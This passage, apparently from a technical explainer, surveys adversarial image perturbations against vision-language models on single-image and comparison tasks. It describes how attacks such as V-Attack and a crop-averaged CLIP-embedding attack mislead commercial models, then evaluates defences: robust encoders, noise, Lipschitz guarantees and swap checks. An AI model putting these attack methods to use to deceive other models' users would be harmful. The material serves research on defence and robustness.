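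The very low success rates for the chosen phrase are specific to this attack. Liu and Lao think the second network loses much of the phrase when it converts the picture into a perturbation. Attacks that aim for an object instead of exact words succeed far more often.

### What if there are only two possible answers?

When a model writes free text, a disturbance almost never produces a particular web address by accident, so even one appearance suggests that the attacker had some control. But if the model is choosing between two answers, an attack that only makes it guess still produces the attacker's answer half the time.

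One way to measure control is to compute two perturbations for each pair, one pushing the model towards "left" and the other towards "right", and compare the results:

$$\text{control} = P(\text{left} \mid \text{pushed left}) - P(\text{left} \mid \text{pushed right})$$

The table assumes that "left" is correct for half the pairs and that the model gets everything right without an attack.

| Effect of the attack | Answers "left" when pushed left | Answers "left" when pushed right | Control |
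|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reduces the model to guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always produces "left" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Controls half the pairs, no effect on the rest | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Controls every pair | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

All three attacks in the middle of the table usually have a success rate of 50%. The Feature Guidance Attack on BEiT3 controlled the model's answers, since it reversed almost every correct one.

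Control over a model's answer is not evidence about its reasoning. An attacker who can make the model detect extra dogs in either picture can fully control which one it picks as having more dogs, yet the model may be comparing the false counts correctly every time.

### Single-image attacks on commercial models

Attacks that don't use the target's weights can make commercial models misperceive a single picture, often in the way the attacker chose. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to make a model mistake one object for another, such as a dog for a cat, without changing how it interprets the rest of the scene. Using public CLIP encoders, the attack finds the value vectors in the last attention layer that best match the word for the original object and pushes them towards the word for the new one. These vectors carry more local detail than the encoder's final output, which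 mixes in information from the whole picture.

Nie and colleagues tested 300 photographs with a budget of 16/255, asking each model to write a caption and answer questions about the object. A reply scores 1 if it names only the attacker's object, 0 if it names only the original, and 0.5 otherwise, including when it names neither. They call the average score an attack success rate, but it isn't the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column gives the possible range of that share for each caption score.

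| Model | Caption score | Question score | Captions naming only the attacker's object |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.589 | 0.378 | 18–59% |
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 7–53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0–44% |
| Claude 4 | 0.263 | 0.217 | 0–26% |

The attack has an effect, because the weakest older attack scored only about 0.03 on GPT-4o. But a score of 0.5 could mean that the model named the attacker's object half the time, or that it never named the object and only became vague. VisInject was designed to remove this ambiguity.

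Newer models are vulnerable too. Zhao, Li and colleagues published *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* in February 2026 and have since tested its attack on later models. The attack alters one picture so that its embeddings from a set of CLIP encoders resemble those of a target picture. An earlier version matched one random crop of each picture at every step, but even heavily overlapping crops gave almost unrelated gradients. The new version averages the gradients over ten crops and also steers the altered picture towards a few others similar to the target.

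The main test used 100 pairs of pictures, one to alter and one to imitate, so it did not ask models to compare images. Attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and succeeded if a language model judged the target model's description of the altered picture similar enough to its description of the imitated one. A stricter measure required the description of the altered picture to include every keyword that people had assigned to the imitated picture.

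| Model | Judged a success | All keywords present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 47% |
| o3 | 98% | 23% |

The exact figures are uncertain. Another part of the paper gives a rate of only 58% for GPT-6 Luna, apparently with the same settings. On 1,000 pairs, the rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were 53% and 52%. These rates also depend heavily on the perturbation budget, and fell to 13% and 20% at 4/255.

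The perturbations weren't completely invisible either. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, people looking for altered pictures identified 42% of those with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27% of those with a budget of 8/255.

Extra reasoning offered little protection. Zhao and colleagues attacked GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort and succeeded 100%, 96% and 99% of the time. In one case, o3 flagged the centre of a picture as uncertain and zoomed in, but its final answer still stayed close to the picture the attacker had imitated. In a similar case from Nie and colleagues, o3 tried to identify an animal by its biological features and, after 12 seconds, called a dog a cat. Both times, the model seems to have reasoned from a mistaken perception of the picture. This supports misperception as a cause of errors under attack, at least for single pictures.

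### Has anyone tested comparisons on current models?

No one seems to have published an equivalent test of the leading models of 2026 on comparison tasks. The closest evidence is the single example in which Grok 4.2 misjudged which of two men was in better shape, and the attempt to transfer PRAC to two small commercial models, which had almost no effect.

The single-image results allow a rough guess about pairs of images. Suppose an attack changes which main object the model recognizes in 60% of pictures, independently for each picture. If two pictures each show a dog and an attacker alters both, the model would judge "Both images show a dog" false in 84% of cases. It would judge "At least one image shows a dog" false in only 36%, because the attack would have to succeed on both pictures.

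The guess could easily be wrong in either direction, because a clean picture of a dog beside an altered one might help a model notice the alteration, or the altered picture might disturb how it interprets the clean one. These attacks try to make a model mistake, say, a dog for a cat, but many comparisons also depend on details the attacks don't target, such as the number of dogs.

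## Which defences have been tested, and would they protect a comparison?

The best-tested defence is a more robust image encoder, which helps a lot with questions about one image. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) used one to raise a LLaVA model's accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to 30%. Nobody knows how well such an encoder would protect a comparison, because neither this June study nor a similar one from July tested questions about several images.

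### Robust image encoders

Adversarial training attacks the model while it is learning:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta,\, t),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an ordinary attack, usually a few steps of PGD against the current model. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model answers correctly when shown the altered picture. With three PGD steps, this takes roughly four times the computation of normal training.

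Retraining only the image encoder takes less compute. FARE, an earlier method, trains the new encoder so that its features for an altered picture stay close to the original encoder's features for the clean one. The new encoder can replace the original in an existing VLM without further training.

The July study, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, adds captions to this idea. If $F_0$ is the original encoder, $F$ the new one and $x'$ the altered picture, their method, DAFT, minimises

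$$\Big[\cos\big(F(x'), c_{wrong}\big) - \cos\big(F(x'), c_{right}\big) + 0.2\Big]_+ + 0.5\,\big\|F_0(x) - F(x')\big\|^2$$

Here $c_{right}$ is the vector for the picture's own caption, and $c_{wrong}$ is the vector for the most similar caption from another picture in the same training batch. The first term drops to zero once the right caption scores 0.2 higher than the wrong one. The second term serves the same purpose as FARE.

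The researchers put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and ran white-box attacks on 1,000 samples from each dataset. These are the average accuracies on four sets of questions about single pictures:

| Encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA (trained with category labels) | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% |

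DAFT lowers accuracy on clean images by 7.8 points. It outperforms FARE by only about one point, and most of the protection comes from the part the two methods share.

Malik and colleagues argue that an encoder can become only so robust if its new features must stay close to those of CLIP. They used encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on huge collections of images and text, and trained LLaVA to work with them. The next table gives averages for the same four datasets, with 500 pictures from each. The stronger attack targets several accepted answers, then tries again at higher numerical precision on the pictures on which it failed.

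| Encoder | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.5% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on labelled photos only | 36.6% | 26.1% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial training on images and text | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with the rest of LLaVA also trained adversarially | 49.4% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

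The best model loses about five points on clean pictures. Under the stronger attack at 8/255, it scores higher than DAFT did at 4/255, although the two studies' test samples and training differ. Adversarial training of the rest of the model helps only if the encoder is already robust. With a standard CLIP encoder, this training lowered clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at zero.

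Average accuracy can hide larger losses on the details that many comparisons depend on, such as a printed weight or a small difference between two products. DAFT lowered clean accuracy by 10 points on general questions (VQAv2) but by 20 on questions about text in pictures (TextVQA), from 45.3% to 25.2%. In Wang and colleagues' classification tests, the DAFT encoder's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 93.7% on ten broad categories, but from 79.6% to 46.5% on kinds of flower. The encoder trained on images and text lost only about four points on TextVQA, so enough training may avoid the problem.

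Some rough arithmetic suggests what robust encoders might do for a pair. On VQAv2, the best model in the June study scored 67.6% without an attack and 42.8% under the stronger one, so about 63% of its accuracy survived. If a comparison needed a correct reading of both pictures, and the attack affected each reading independently, about 40% would survive. An attacker who coordinates the two perturbations could do more damage. A defender could prepare for this by altering both pictures during training:

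$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_1,\,\delta_2} L\big(f_\theta(x_1+\delta_1,\; x_2+\delta_2,\; t),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Both studies altered a single picture.

Results for transfer attacks are more encouraging. Malik and colleagues computed perturbations of 8/255 on LLaVA with one encoder and tested them on versions of LLaVA with other encoders. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are two related encoders with large-scale adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on VQAv2.

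| Attack computed on | Standard CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.7% | 66.7% | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| Standard CLIP | 32.8% | 66.3% | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| FARE | 44.5% | 22.6% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| AdvXL-H | 73.5% | 62.6% | 30.4% | 62.4% |
| AdvXL-G | 70.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% | 35.3% |

Attacks computed on standard CLIP have almost no effect on the robust encoders. Many attackers use public CLIP encoders as surrogates, so switching a model to a robust encoder could also stop many existing attacks on comparisons. The protection would weaken once attackers started using robust encoders as surrogates.

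Using a robust encoder alongside a standard one doesn't work. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both AdvXL-G and CLIP, its accuracy on VQAv2 at 8/255 was 30.2%, lower than with either encoder alone. Warning the standard model in the prompt that the picture might be altered also gave it very little protection.

### Adding random noise before the model answers

Some defences change the pictures, which doesn't require retraining the model. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each picture before LLaVA processed it. With the standard CLIP encoder, this raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and it barely affected accuracy on clean pictures.

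Noise works as a defence because the attacker's perturbation depends on many precise pixel changes, while the ordinary content of a picture doesn't. Without noise, the CLIP features of an altered picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the clean picture. Strong noise raised this to 0.71, which is only a partial recovery, since the adversarially trained model had a similarity of about 0.95 even without noise.

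The attacker could partly adapt to the defence. They had the model's weights and knew that the system added noise, but not which random noise it would draw. They averaged the loss over many noisy versions of each picture, much as in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The defence held up, but Malik and colleagues warn that the results don't extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers.

Comparisons carry an extra risk because changing two pictures independently can create or erase the difference that the question is about. If two photos show four dogs each and a random crop removes a dog at the edge of one, the counts no longer match. Random colour changes could make the darker of two shirts look lighter. Malik and colleagues used only noise, but noise can hide small print, and it makes it much harder to tell which photo is sharper.

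Suppose noise shifts each picture's score randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the correct answer leads by 0.2. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed, the margin between the two scores has a standard deviation of $0.15\sqrt{2} \approx 0.21$, and the noise flips the answer 17% of the time. With the same margin, the noise would flip the answer to a question about one picture 9% of the time.

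Applying the same random change to both pictures should help. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two shifts, the standard deviation of the margin is

$$0.15\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the answer flips only 2% of the time. This works best when the pictures are nearly identical. The system could instead run the model nine times, with independent noise each time, and take the majority answer, which would lower the error rate from 17% to about 1%. Neither method restores a detail that the noise has hidden in every version.

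### What does protecting each image guarantee?

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack might still succeed. A guarantee needs a proven limit on how far any perturbation can move a score. Suppose that for every picture and every perturbation within the budget,

$$|s(x+\delta) - s(x)| \le L\epsilon$$

The constant $L$ measures how steep the score can get. In a comparison with margin $D = s(x_1) - s(x_2)$, altering one picture can lower $D$ by at most $L\epsilon$. Altering both can lower it by at most $2L\epsilon$, because one score can fall while the other rises. The answer is therefore safe when

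$$D > L\epsilon \;\;\text{(one altered picture)}, \qquad D > 2L\epsilon \;\;\text{(two altered pictures)}$$

With $L = 20$ and a budget of 8/255, these thresholds are 0.63 and 1.25.

| Margin | Safe if one is altered | Safe if both are altered | Largest safe budget, one | Largest safe budget, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 6.4/255 | 3.2/255 |
| 0.9 | yes | no guarantee | 11.5/255 | 5.7/255 |
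| 1.5 | yes | yes | 19.1/255 | 9.6/255 |

So a defence that guarantees a comparison against one altered picture guarantees it against only half the budget when the attacker can alter both.

The factor of two applies only to some questions. The answer to "Both images show a dog" depends on the smaller of two margins, which moves by at most $L\epsilon$ even if the attacker alters both pictures. For a question about the total number of dogs in $k$ pictures, the changes can add up to $kL\epsilon$. When a model picks the best of eight photos, its choice can't change if the top score leads the second by more than $2L\epsilon$, even if the attacker alters all eight, because the outcome depends on the gap between two scores at a time.

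*LipSim* describes a similarity metric with a guarantee of this kind. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, so its output can't move further than its input in Euclidean distance. The network first learns to imitate DreamSim's vectors, then trains on NIGHT, a set of judgements about which of two pictures is closer to a reference. A theorem gives conditions under which an attack cannot change the metric's choice.

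A simple version of such a guarantee follows from the margin for an altered reference, $D = r \cdot (u_1 - u_2)$, where the three vectors have length one. If the vector $r$ can't move further than the picture does, a perturbation of length $\eta$ changes $D$ by at most $\eta\,\|u_1 - u_2\|$. The choice is safe when

$$\eta < \frac{D}{\|u_1 - u_2\|}$$

With a margin $D$ of 0.2 and candidate vectors 0.8 apart, no perturbation shorter than 0.25 can change the choice. The margin can't exceed the distance between the vectors, $\|u_1 - u_2\|$, so the safe length is never more than 1. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by one level out of 255 gives a perturbation of length 1.52, so this kind of guarantee can't cover even a budget of 1/255, let alone 8/255. It can still be useful against shorter perturbations, since DreamSim lost half its accuracy at a length of 0.5.

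Extending the guarantee to a full VLM would be hard because the limit would have to cover the whole model. The standard method multiplies the limits of the individual layers. If each of 32 layers can amplify a change by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 430,000, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

### LAMP against two defences

Ishmam and colleagues tested defences on Mantis-Eval, a multi-image benchmark. Without a defence, LAMP's fixed patterns had a success rate of 73.43% against Mantis-CLIP. Random Noise Defense (Qin and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to 70.23%, and Blacklight (Li and colleagues, 2022) reduced it to 69.21%. Mantis-CLIP gets about 44% of these questions wrong without an attack, so the defences removed only 11% and 14% of the errors that LAMP added.

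This is weak evidence about LAMP's strength, because both defences target attackers who query the model repeatedly, and LAMP computes its patterns without querying the target. A query-based attacker sends many slightly different pictures and uses the answers to work out which changes help. Random Noise Defense makes small differences between the answers unreliable, and Blacklight checks for suspiciously similar queries.

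The comparison with a rival attack is also unreliable. Ishmam and colleagues report success rates of 56.33% and 20.21% for the rival against the two defences, but they attribute these figures to an attack called Pandora's Box in one table and to X-Transfer in another. The 20.21% is less than half of Mantis-CLIP's error rate without an attack. Either Blacklight and the attack together made the model much more accurate, which is very unlikely, or this figure measures something else.

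A robust encoder would be a much better test. LAMP computes its patterns through a standard CLIP encoder, and in the June study, perturbations computed through a standard encoder hardly affected robust ones. But a robust encoder might not stop LAMP, because its patterns also worked on models with quite different encoders and its budget of 12/255 is larger than the June study's.

### Checks a deployed system could make

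A system can ask the same comparison question with the images swapped and reject the answer if the model picks a different picture. If the question mentions left and right, the system has to swap those words too. How well this detects an attack depends on what the attack does.

| Effect of the attack | Share of wrong answers the swap would catch |
|---|---|
| The model always picks the first picture | all |
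| The model guesses independently each time | half |
| The model prefers the same wrong picture in both orders | none |

LAMP's only published example of two swapped pictures belongs in the last row, and a perturbation that makes a product look better would probably have the same effect. The check is more useful against someone who manipulates the order of the images.

Another check is to ask about each image alone and reject the direct answer if the separate results contradict it. This misses any attack that makes the model misperceive an image even when shown alone, because the false counts then support the wrong answer. In the earlier invented example of 100 attacked pairs, the check would catch 40 and miss 60.

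Both checks also raise false alarms. GPT-4o failed PairBench's symmetry test on 8.5% of pairs with no attacker involved. If a swap check had the same false alarm rate and 10 of every 10,000 comparisons were under attack, it would flag about 850 unattacked comparisons and catch at most 10 attacks. That may be acceptable if a flag only makes the system ask a person before making an expensive purchase, but not if it blocks the answer.

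The system could also run the question through a second model with a different encoder and check whether the answers agree. Malik and colleagues' transfer results support this, since an attack that lowered the standard model's accuracy on VQAv2 to 32.8% left the FARE version at 66.3%. The two models have to answer separately, because combining their encoders in one model gave no such protection. If a question has only two possible answers and the perturbation fools both models, they will always agree on the wrong one, and the check will miss the attack. Zhao and colleagues' attack, computed on several public encoders at once, fooled most of the commercial models they tested, so a second model from another company may not be different enough.
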